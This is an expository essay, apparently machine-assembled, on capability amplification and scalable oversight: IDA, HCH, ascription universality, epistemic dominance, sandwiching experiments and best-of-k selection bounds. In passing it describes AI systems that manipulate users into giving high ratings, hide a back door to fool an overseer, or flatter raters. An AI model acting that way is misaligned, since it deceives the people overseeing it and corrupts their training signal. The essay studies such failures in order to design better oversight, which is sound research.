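# Can capability amplification be more reliable than the human overseer it starts from?

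## The question and the procedure it concerns

Capability amplification is a proposed method for getting good decisions from a decision-maker too weak to reach them alone. A person or an AI model works on a problem and can consult many copies of the weaker decision-maker. Developers then use what this group produces to train the next AI system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in 2016 and later worked on it at OpenAI. The problem he had in mind has since become a practical one, because developers train AI systems on human judgements of their outputs, and those outputs are getting hard for humans to judge. If the group judges better than its human member would alone, training can continue past the point where that person could no longer tell good work from bad.

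### Where the training signal comes from

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, such as a correct label or a score for its output. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by who or what can provide this signal. A program can provide it for a game of Go, because the rules determine who has won. Most useful tasks have no such program, so a human demonstrates the task or judges the attempt, for instance by deciding whether a car drives "well". For some tasks, neither a program nor a human can provide the signal directly. Nobody can take in enough of a national economy, or of the activity on a large computer network, to tell whether an AI system is managing it properly. Waiting for the outcome is possible in principle, but in transit planning each data point would take about ten years to arrive.

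Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that developers turned to human judgement because people can often recognise a good output even when they could not have described it in a formula. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of outputs. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences, and developers then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some pipelines use an AI judge for the comparisons instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. Developers still use human raters too. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site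 404 Media that OpenAI uses human trainers to rate its models' answers. The headline added that the trainers had cheated with AI.

The overseer is the person or system that judges an AI system's outputs and so supplies its training signal. It can be an annotator, a reward model, or a person working with AI assistants. The overseer's mistakes affect what the system learns. Labellers who cannot follow a correct answer may mark it down, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, and the system then learns to avoid such answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which judges who are short of time reward work that looks good but isn't.

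Shi and colleagues also measured how well unaided humans now judge. On 3,957 questions from eight safety-related datasets, with tasks such as spotting an AI agent's unsafe plan, committees of three people answered correctly 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 65.3%. The researchers chose datasets on which models do badly, so these figures do not carry over to easier material. The committees and the model sometimes erred on different questions, with only the committee right on 12.7% and only the model right on 15.5%. An overseer who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78.0%, so there is room to improve on both.

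Scalable oversight is the problem of how humans can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. Amplification is one of several proposed solutions, and whether any of them will work is disputed. In *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text of an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about controlling advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky opened by saying that present human institutions cannot align systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

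### An improving step in place of a goal

Christiano doubted that anyone could dispense with judges by writing down what a powerful AI system should achieve. A simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out nearly everything people care about, and a full statement of their goals would be an enormous project. Long-run consequences arrive too late to train on. Stand-ins for the real goal go wrong when a system pursues them hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction and ends up manipulating users into giving high ratings. Christiano also did not want systems that merely copy people or do whatever looks good to them, because he hoped for systems that would improve on both human ability and human judgement.

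His alternative was to leave the destination undefined and define a step. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A human who answers questions for an hour is a policy in this sense, and so is a language model. Capability amplification takes a policy, A, and uses many calls to it, plus time and tools, to implement a better policy, A⁺. The intended behaviour of a powerful system is then whatever a long series of such steps leads to. (What "better" means without a stated goal, and whether some policies lie beyond any series of steps, are hard questions of their own.)

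An amplification step looks easier than building a good and powerful system outright, because the builders already have a policy almost as good as the one they want and A⁺ is allowed to be extremely inefficient. Christiano imagined a policy that answers in one second and a full day to produce the improved answer, enough time for 86,400 consecutive calls to the policy. He acknowledged that these advantages might be slight, in which case the step would involve most of the difficulty of the original problem.

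In his worked example, someone has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, with help from a question-answering system A. Asked directly, A replies "I don't know." The person then asks how to quantify solubility in water, and A replies that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks A how much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and A together implement A⁺, which has answered a question that A alone could not. A's definition of solubility replaced a vague comparison with two quantities that A could supply, and the person chose the questions and compared the two quantities.

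### The loop

A⁺ is too slow for everyday use, so developers use distillation to train a fast model that reproduces A⁺'s answers or gives answers A⁺ approves of. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round, and the full scheme repeats the round many times.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. At the start a human, H, works alone and trains a model, A[0], to do the job as H would do it. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it is fast, and H can run many copies. H then takes the job on again with the copies as staff. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another orders lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H puts the results together. This larger system, Amplify(H, A[0]), now acts as the overseer and trains a new model, A[1], to reach the same results quickly. H next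 works with copies of A[1], and that system trains A[2]. In general

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t])).

The human stays the same from round to round, and only the assistants change.

Cotra assumes that A[0] comes out nearly as able as H, but the loop can start with a weaker model. Christiano and colleagues begin with one that answers at random, so it can't help H at first. The model first learns the answers that H can give unaided. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces the model can answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

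One of their toy tasks makes the climb visible. A permutation σ rearranges 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k applications of it, written σᵏ(x). The overseer can look up a single application and knows one trick:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one further application when the number is odd. Single look-ups suffice for powers 2 and 3. A model that has learned those brings powers 4 to 7 within the overseer's reach, and later rounds add 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. On this task and four others the model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. The overseer, however, was a hand-written program, so the results leave open whether people can split up real problems in a comparable way.

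DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by a similar loop. Its neural network proposed moves, a slow search through possible continuations improved on those proposals, and the network then trained on the search's choices. The rules of Go determined who had won, but amplification has no such outside check. The human's way of dividing a question and combining the replies implicitly defines a good answer, so the model learns any flaws in that method.

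Christiano also described an idealised limit of the procedure, in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. If each person asks three subquestions and distillation loses nothing, the answer draws on the work of 4 people after one round, 13 after two, and 88,573 after ten, none of whom has more time than Hugh had at the start.

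Nobody could run HCH, but it limits what the scheme could accomplish. William Saunders observes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that one can find this limit by asking what an overseer could do by delegating to copies of itself. If no arrangement of Hughs could solve a problem, more rounds will not help.

### Capability, reliability and two kinds of error

In the solubility example, A⁺ is more capable than A because it answers a harder question than A could. Reliability, the probability that a policy does not fail on the inputs it receives, is separate from capability, and the same procedure can reduce it. A alone said that it did not know, which misled nobody. A⁺ builds its answer from three replies, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. If A had given the figure for salt as 3,600 grams, A⁺ would have confidently reported that salt is more soluble.

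A comment under Saunders's post makes a related distinction between having a target (a definition of good behaviour that a system could in principle learn) and hitting it. HCH is a candidate target. Even a proof that HCH would judge wisely would not establish how often a trained model that approximates it will fail.

Failures also differ in whether comparing copies of a policy would catch them. Random errors occur independently in each copy. If a model gets the salt figure wrong one time in a hundred, another copy will almost certainly get it right, and comparing the two will expose the error. A shared error affects most or all copies on the same input, so comparison is less likely to reveal it. For example, if the model learned a wrong figure from its training data, every copy will repeat it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the figure is right.

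Human judgement also has consistent leanings, which more copies of the same judge would only repeat. Developers usually average their raters' scores, on the assumption that disagreement is noise. Jafari and colleagues tested this assumption with three psychiatrists, who each rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the customary minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. From interviews, the researchers attributed these differences to incompatible clinical outlooks, centred on safety, on keeping the patient engaged and on cultural context. Three raters are a small sample, but the result matters for amplification because HCH consists of copies of one person. An HCH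 built from any of these psychiatrists would start with that psychiatrist's outlook at every level.

Whether such a leaning is an error depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several roles. On this view, annotators who stand in for a system's designers err when their answers differ from what the designers would have said, while those who supply evidence about a fact err when they get the fact wrong. Experimenters can count the second kind of error.

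### One round and many

Can a single round give better feedback than the unaided human? If so, does the gain persist over repeated rounds, when each round's model becomes the next round's assistant? Human and model errors differ in Shi and colleagues' data, which gives some reason to hope for a gain from one round but much less reason to expect gains from ten.

A round of amplification and distillation increases ability only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. Measurements of both amounts in the first round may not hold in the tenth, when the questions are harder and the human has not changed. Reliability can also fall even as ability rises. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the permutation task. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was at the next easier level, because it needed several correct replies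 from the model to produce one correct answer.

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an evaluator that learns alongside the model it judges may adapt to the same errors as the model. These errors can then accumulate until the evaluator marks every output correct.

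## What "better" can mean when the target is undefined

Calling amplified feedback "better" seems to require a standard, but people wanted amplification because they had no standard to train on. If someone could reliably tell which of two transit plans was better, developers could train on that person's verdicts and would not need a staff of assistants.

Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this circularity. In 2016, Christiano defined the better policy as the one people would prefer. In 2019, he defined "better" by whose beliefs an onlooker would trust. Experimenters instead pick questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from the overseer. These approaches can lead to different judgments of the same work.

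### Preferring one policy to another

In the 2016 proposal, A ⪰ B means that, whatever situations arise in practice, people would like policy A no less than policy B. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. If A is better at chemistry questions and B is better at legal ones, neither A ⪰ B nor B ⪰ A is true. A commenter suggested averaging over the situations people expect, which would rank nearly every pair, but admitted that this is a much weaker claim, since a policy can do well on average and still fail disastrously in rare situations.

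A single amplification may not get far, so Christiano also defined how far a series of them can go. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run cheaply, for instance everything that a ten-layer neural network could do. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from A to C, and the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy in the chain:

A⁺ ⪰ B₁, B₁⁺ ⪰ B₂, …, Bₙ⁺ ⪰ C.

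Each link corresponds to one round of the loop. Developers distil A⁺ into a fast policy, B₁, which may be somewhat worse than A⁺. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

A simpler definition would leave out the intermediate policies and call C reachable from A if amplifying A repeatedly eventually produced a policy at least as good as C. Another commenter explained that this fails because B may be reachable from A in this sense, and C from B, although C is not reachable from A. The reason is that a better policy can be a worse assistant. Suppose that A⁺ gives more accurate answers than B but never shows its working. Users may prefer A⁺ every time, but B⁺ can still beat A⁺⁺, because someone who has to combine twenty answers can use B's working to see which of them to doubt.

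Christiano's chain allows for this, because developers can step down from A⁺ to B and amplify B instead. (If A ⪰ B always implied A⁺ ⪰ B⁺, the two definitions would agree.) But somebody has to find the right B. An enormous number of policies are no better than A⁺, and a commenter also pointed out that nobody has a method for identifying those that will amplify well. A policy can therefore be reachable even though no developer would ever find the route to it.

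An obstruction divides 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 has an amplification as good as any policy in 𝓗. If some policy is unreachable from A, there is an obstruction, with A and everything reachable from it in 𝓛 and the rest in 𝓗. If a policy in 𝓛 had an amplification that matched a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable too, and so would belong in 𝓛. A researcher who proves that there is an obstruction just above the policies a method can already reach has found the method's exact limit. One candidate for an obstruction is knowledge that takes longer to acquire than any single copy of the person has.

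Christiano hoped that researchers could also learn something about values from a proven obstruction, because they could then ask whether anyone can define good behaviour for the policies in 𝓗. A commenter found this circular, since separating 𝓛 from 𝓗 already requires ranking policies as good or bad. The comment seems right, because reachability and obstructions only organise a ranking that people have to supply.

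### Where repeated amplification leads

Christiano described an endpoint for amplification that can be defined without a ranking. Let H be the person, together with any tools other than the policy being amplified. Starting from ∅, the first amplification, ∅⁺, is a computation that calls on H. The second, ∅⁺⁺, calls on H and ∅⁺. But ∅⁺ consists only of calls to H and some simple steps, so ∅⁺⁺ can be written as a longer computation that calls on H alone. The same holds for every later amplification. Under fairly mild assumptions, the series converges to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged. Ω closely resembles HCH, the endless hierarchy of people consulting copies of themselves. Nobody could compute Ω, but its definition is short because the person and the procedure determine it.

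A short definition does not make the endpoint, Ω, good. A procedure that made each answer slightly more flattering than the last might also reach an endpoint. Calling Ω good requires trusting either H's way of dividing questions and combining answers or the ranking used to judge each step an improvement.

### Whose happiness counts

The ordering depends on what makes people happy, and those people are the same fallible overseers whose judgement amplification was supposed to improve. So it matters whether they rank policies by how the outputs look to them or by what they would think if they knew more.

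*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes some of the biases that would affect a ranking if the overseer judged by what she sees. Reward models tend to favour longer responses, possibly because informative answers are often long, or because tired raters use length as a sign of quality. Raters may also endorse answers that match their own beliefs, which teaches systems to tell people what they already think. A policy that padded its answers and agreed with everyone could therefore rank above an honest one. A long chain of such steps would produce policies that ranked higher but were worse by any standard the overseer would accept on reflection.

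Google DeepMind therefore aims for feedback on a single output that is as good as the human could give if she understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Nobody can consult such a person, so it hopes to come close by using AI to explain those reasons to the real overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI system that has learned to find flaws can point to a few lines that a person can quickly judge. This helps when the flaw fits into a few lines. The paper acknowledges that some of a system's reasons may come from patterns in a huge dataset that nobody can put into words. It is hard to say what "understanding" those reasons would mean.

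Christiano thought that a ranking could be useful without much of this detail. Even a system with a poor grasp of human values could work out that people don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of their AI systems, and that they don't want those systems to lose out to competitors. It could learn the finer points later. He conceded that such a system would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he did not consider this a catastrophic problem. A commenter worried that if the system misunderstands what people find terrible, formal control over it may not help much, because computers act faster than the people in charge of them.

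### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano shifted the focus from what people like to what the overseer knows. An overseer that knows everything known to the system it judges would be hard to fool. For example, if the system proposes a computer design with a hidden back door and has good reason to think the back door will work, the overseer has that reason too and can give the design a lower rating. Christiano called this property ascription universality. He expected better definitions to follow, and chose an awkward name partly to save better terms for them.

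An observer can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. Most computations don't answer questions, so the observer has to infer their beliefs from what they do. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves suggest which lines of play it expects to go well. If a program outputs 1 for a certain prime number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, it in a sense "knows" that the number is prime. Different methods attribute different beliefs to the same computation. Christiano did not choose between them, and required the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would attribute. He did not formally define "reasonable", and said only that the method must not do the hard work itself.

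One commenter objected that nobody can infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational the system is. Christiano, replying to a different question, said he did not need there to be a fact about what a system believes. He argued that silly or arbitrary attributions of belief do no harm because the overseer can easily match them, and that the overseer's task is hard only where substantial computation has made the system's beliefs accurate.

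### Epistemic dominance

Even a better-informed overseer will almost certainly be less accurate on some quantities if there are enough of them to estimate, so we can't require better beliefs to be more accurate on every quantity. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance of rain. One of them learns, correctly, that the air pressure is falling and raises her estimate to 60%, but it stays dry. She knew everything the other forecaster knew, plus one more true fact, yet her estimate was further from the truth.

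Christiano's substitute is epistemic dominance, which depends on whom a third party would trust. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, dominates another, 𝔼², if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Each 𝔼 is a table of estimates. 𝔼¹ belongs to the overseer, 𝔼² to the system it judges, and the plain 𝔼 to an onlooker from whose point of view the comparison is made. X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, and Φ is information about what the overseer and the system believe. The left side is the onlooker's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the onlooker, after learning Φ, expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. Dominance requires the two sides to be equal for every X and every permitted Φ.

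Suppose an overseer has checked 100 contracts and gives each an 80% chance of containing a serious flaw. The AI system that wrote them puts the chance at 30% for fifty of them and at 90% for the other fifty. Let X be 1 if a contract has a serious flaw and 0 otherwise. If the onlooker expects 40 of the 50 contracts in each group to be flawed, she accepts the overseer's 80% whatever the system's estimate, and the condition holds, at least for this X and these opinions.

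Now suppose that she expects 35 flawed contracts in the group that the system rates safer and 45 in the other. She still expects 80 in all, so she still thinks the overseer is right on average. But for a contract that the overseer puts at 80% and the system at 30%, the left side of the equation is now 0.7 and the right side 0.8. Dominance fails because the system's estimates reflect information about these contracts that the overseer has missed. A system that can predict where the overseer's estimates are too high or too low can exploit the overseer even if those estimates are right on average.

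Christiano limited Φ to "nice" information, which roughly means simple facts about a limited number of estimates, known to limited precision. This is meant to prevent paradoxes. For example, let X be the claim that the overseer gives X a probability below 50%. An onlooker who learns that the probability is below 50% knows that X is true, so they can no longer agree with the overseer. Christiano said that quantities that depend on the overseer's own behaviour were particularly tricky, and he wasn't sure he had exactly the right condition.

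*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contains a theorem that addresses a similar difficulty for logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them with further computation. Roughly, if the method finds that its later probability for a statement will be above p, its current probability is already about p or more. The theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off at p, so it uses a weight that changes gradually over a short interval.

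### Trust and accuracy

Philosophers have studied a close relative of dominance in their work on when to defer to experts. For Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference done better*, to defer to someone is to prefer making any decision with that person's opinions instead of your own. The corresponding condition has the name total trust. As Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, writes it, a person with estimates π totally trusts an expert with estimates P if

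π(X | P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, the person's own estimate is at least t as well.

Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert to be at least as accurate as you are under every strictly proper score, and Molinari gave a more direct proof that covers all quantities together. A strictly proper score marks forecasts so that forecasters expect their best mark if they report what they really believe. A person can coherently expect an expert to be more accurate under every such score, even though greater actual accuracy on every quantity is out of reach.

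Total trust is also easier to satisfy than Christiano's equality. Suppose an overly cautious expert says 75% about events that happen 90% of the time and, equally often, 25% about events that happen 10% of the time. Someone who can only say 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with the expert's 0.11, and would do better to let her decide. Her opinions on these events pass the test for total trust but fail Christiano's equality, because anyone who hears her say 75% should put the probability at 90%.

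The difference matters for overseers who doubt themselves. Dorst and colleagues point out that rules that require people simply to adopt an expert's opinion become inconsistent when the expert is not certain of deserving deference. A sensible overseer would often have that doubt. However, total trust compares the expert only with the person deciding whether to defer, so it does not establish whether the AI system being judged knows more than either of them.

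### From dominance to universality

Some computations will always be too sophisticated for a given overseer to dominate. Christiano therefore let the overseer, written A[C], vary with the computation C it judges. Ideally A[C] would be only slightly more powerful than C, and it might be able to inspect C's workings. A family of overseers is ascription universal, from the onlooker's point of view, if A[C] dominates C for every C.

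This requirement is demanding, because a computation may have found methods that work without anyone knowing why. Suppose C searches through programs until it finds one that labels pictures well, then applies it to new pictures. The program's past success is a reason to trust whatever it has inferred about a picture's contents, so A[C] has to know it too. Christiano discussed several practical designs, including human-judged debates in which the AI debaters train jointly with C. He thought none of them was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

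Christiano had also given a shorter definition, under which a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any others one could attribute to it. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, a question posted to an online forum, offers an automatic streetlight as a counterexample. When the light is on, it "believes" that it is dark outside. It passes because it knows so little that nobody could attribute anything more informative to it, yet it would make a hopeless overseer. The longer definition excludes the streetlight by comparing it with other computations.

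### Trust from whose point of view

Dominance is relative to an onlooker's point of view, and it requires the overseer to know every fact the onlooker knows. One commenter asked about a random number that the onlooker has just thought up. No overseer could estimate it, so every overseer fails. To fix this, the commenter proposed giving the onlooker the overseer's estimate of X first, then checking only whether further information about the two sets of beliefs would change her mind.

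Christiano replied with a counterexample that goes roughly like this. A manager asks how much a factory produces, but only she knows which of two factories she means. The overseer knows that one makes 100 units a day and the other 300, so it estimates 200. Hearing the two separate figures gives the manager her answer, but the overseer still doesn't know which figure is right. The overseer therefore also fails the repaired test, again because of something only the onlooker, here the manager, knew.

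Because universality depends on a point of view, a debate that Alice judges can't be universal for Christiano unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might believe that an AI system serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, disagree. Christiano replied that this is true of any product that engineers build. He also argued that trust is enough for the purpose, since people work on AI safety because they expect something to go wrong. If they come to believe that the overseer knows whatever the system knows, they no longer expect the system to trick it and lose that reason to worry. The belief must also survive any permitted information about what the overseer and the system think.

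The problem is harder when the person inside HCH sees only short, simple inputs, as a protection against manipulation. That person can't use everything an ordinary person knows, so researchers would have to assess the scheme from an equally restricted point of view. A commenter asked why anyone should rely on such an assessment. Christiano compared it to being convinced that you would expect good results from an AI system if you didn't know much chemistry. The system might still cause a chemical disaster that you could have foreseen, but he thought you should be fairly happy overall. He conceded that a statement of this kind was a symptom of a deficient definition. He wanted an account of *justified* belief that didn't involve an onlooker at all, and noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without getting far enough.

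The defence is reasonable as advice to someone deciding whether to run a system. It does not establish that an overseer is reliable, because reliability depends on how often the overseer actually fails, and an onlooker can be wrong about that. Two computations that give identical answers have the same record, but Christiano observed that an onlooker could still trust only one of them, for example because it had worked out a result while the other contained a lucky guess.

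Some of the difficulty comes from letting the overseer's estimate replace the onlooker's own. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output alongside the rest of their evidence. Someone who does this can benefit from an overseer that lacks some of her knowledge, as the factory manager did. But she then has to do the weighing herself, on questions that were already too hard for her.

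### Questions with hidden answers

Experimenters can avoid much of this by testing overseers on questions that somebody else can answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group must get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. If a method brings their judgments closer to the clinicians', it has made them better overseers.

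In the design's inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then check whether the non-experts were right, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and start again. Eventually the non-experts should succeed at the first attempt, without input from the experts, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. A real overseer will have no experts to consult, so the non-experts have to learn when their confidence is justified as well as how to get good answers.

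Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of practice-exam questions, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per story. Published answers replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Participants did better with the assistant than either they or the model did alone.

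The simplifications limit what this shows about oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A real overseer would have to judge that without the answers. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants because they had beaten the model without help. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants also makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help. Even among the rest, the gap between participants and the model on MMLU was small. Unaided participants averaged 57.2%, the same as the model when asked directly, and the model reached 65.6% only with more elaborate prompting. The published estimate for experts was 90%.

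Later experimenters have created the gap in other ways. Some hide a text from the judge and show it to the AI systems, and others use a weak model to judge a strong one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds drawbacks in both. Hiding a text limits only what the judge knows, while future AI systems may also surpass their judges in reasoning and persuasion. A weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Nobody can check how closely an experiment imitates the future gap, because we don't know what that gap will look like.

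Cotra argues that a method that works in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, has no particular reason to stop working just past the level of the best experts. This is plausible for a model slightly better than the experts, but less so for one far beyond them. A commenter on her proposal doubted even the version with experts available, and gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a way that carries over between fields without major conceptual progress.

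For models that outperform every human at a task, Cotra suggested comparing two groups who have the same assistance. If ordinary people and top hedge-fund analysts each trained a stock-picking model with the same tools, the two models should behave alike. Agreement would be encouraging, but if the tools misled both groups in the same way, the models would agree and both be wrong. She also suggested comparing a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on how the shares actually performed over the following year. This provides correct answers to check against, but only after a year.

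Specialists who each understand part of a problem may be able to replace an expert who understands all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from the feedback of narrow specialists, such as doctors in different fields, none of whom could solve the task alone. The researchers first checked their estimates on standard benchmarks, where the correct answers were known. Most work of this kind depends on an answer key at some stage. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also relied on one in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which compared ways of combining human and AI ratings for fact-checking.

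### The salt question under each definition

Whether A⁺ counts as better than A can depend heavily on the definition, as the question about salt and sugar shows. A alone did not know which was more soluble, but A⁺ used two figures from A to answer sugar. Suppose A gets the salt figure badly wrong one time in a hundred, and A⁺ then confidently answers salt. A⁺ would usually answer a question that A could not, but it would sometimes be confidently wrong where A alone would only have been unsure.

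By Christiano's preference ordering, A⁺ is not better than A if the people doing the ranking know the right answer. In at least one situation they would rather have heard "I don't know", so neither policy ranks above the other. If they average over situations instead, A⁺ ranks higher unless a wrong answer is at least 99 times as bad as a right one is good. A wrong answer is unlikely to be that bad for a question about sugar, but it quite possibly is for one about the dose of a drug. People who know nothing about solubility and go by what they see would be as pleased with the wrong answer as with the right one, so they would always rank A⁺ above A.

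Dominance depends on what the onlooker knows. An onlooker who knows no chemistry, but knows that one answer in a hundred is wrong, can't adopt an answer that A⁺ gives as certain, though she could adopt it with a probability of 99%. A cook who has made syrup might not accept it even at 99%. If the answer were that salt is more soluble than sugar, she would suspect a mistake, and A⁺ would fail from her point of view because she knows something that its answer doesn't reflect.

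A chemist with a table of solubilities would give A⁺ 99 marks out of 100. A would get none if "I don't know" earns nothing, and about 50 if it has to guess. The size of the gap depends on the marking scheme, but anyone with the table can check the scores. There is no such table for transit plans. People can say which plan they prefer, or whose forecast they trust, without knowing which plan is better. An experimenter can count how often A⁺ is right about solubility, but can only argue that the same method would be right about transit.

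## How repeated attempts and selection can beat a single judgement

The simplest form of amplification is to have a policy attempt the same problem several times and keep the best attempt. Unlike in the salt and sugar example, nobody has to divide the problem into parts. Language models suit this approach because their output is partly random, so a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. The gain depends on the selector, meaning the person, model or program that picks one of the attempts.

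### Generating a good answer and recognising it

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage from identifiability. Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate answer is good. Identifiability is whether the available evidence lets a selector tell a good candidate from a bad one better than chance.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a set of eight will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Someone who picks from the eight at random will still be right only 30% of the time. Taking the most common answer is less accurate than picking at random if most of the wrong attempts agree.

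### How weak comparisons add up

The selector's evidence can be quite weak. In the procedure that Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse, a policy generates k candidates and critics examine each one on its own. A candidate drops out if any critic rejects it. A comparator then looks at the survivors two at a time and votes r times on each pair, with the majority deciding. The candidate that wins the most pairs becomes the answer. The chance of failure satisfies

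ε_loc ≤ ε_prop + k²(1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²).

Here ε_loc is the probability that the procedure selects a bad candidate or rejects them all, and ε_prop is the probability that all k candidates are bad to begin with. Each candidate faces m critic calls, and each call rejects a bad candidate with probability at least β. The comparator's edge is σ, which means that between a good candidate and a bad one it votes for the good one with probability at least ½ + σ. The number of votes, r, is odd to avoid ties. (The subscript "loc" is short for "local", because a long task may need many such choices in a row, and their error probabilities add up.)

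The second term bounds the probability that any bad candidate beats a good one. To do so, a bad candidate must first survive all m critic calls, which happens with probability at most (1 − β)ᵐ. It must then win a majority of votes against the good candidate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, limits the probability of that to e^(−2rσ²). There are fewer than k² pairs of good and bad candidates, so the probability that this happens in any of them is at most k²(1 − β)ᵐe^(−2rσ²). If it happens in none, every good survivor has beaten every bad one, so a good candidate must have the most wins.

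With one good candidate, one bad one, no critics, and a comparator that is right 60% of the time (σ = 0.1), the bad candidate wins a single vote 40% of the time. The factor e^(−2rσ²) is about 0.13 at 101 votes and 0.002 at 301. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the error, and the majority at 101 votes is actually wrong only about 2% of the time. With eight candidates, k² is 64, which raises the bound at 301 votes to about 0.16, but 501 votes bring it below 0.003. The number of votes needed grows with 1/σ², so a comparator that is right 51% of the time needs 30,100 votes to match the bound that a 60% comparator reaches with 301.

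The votes on each pair must be independent, and the comparator must have its edge on every pair of good and bad candidates, not just on average. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy is again 60%, but repeated voting can raise that to at most 67%. The formula also assumes that critics never reject a good candidate. If each critic call wrongly rejects one with probability γ, the limit gains a term mγ, so adding critics eventually does more harm than good.

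### Where more attempts stop helping

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that coverage can be as high as you like without any identifiability. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, of which 99 are acceptable and one is bad, and a model generates all 100 equally often whichever one is bad. Nearly every candidate is good. But a selector should prefer answer 7 to answer 12 when 12 is bad, and 12 to 7 when 7 is bad, and the model's output looks the same in both cases, so more samples don't help the selector choose.

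Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" and "no" equally often, whatever the truth. Eight attempts include the right answer 99.6% of the time, but a selector can't guarantee better than a coin flip unless it has information beyond those answers, such as the result of running a program or a fact about the subject.

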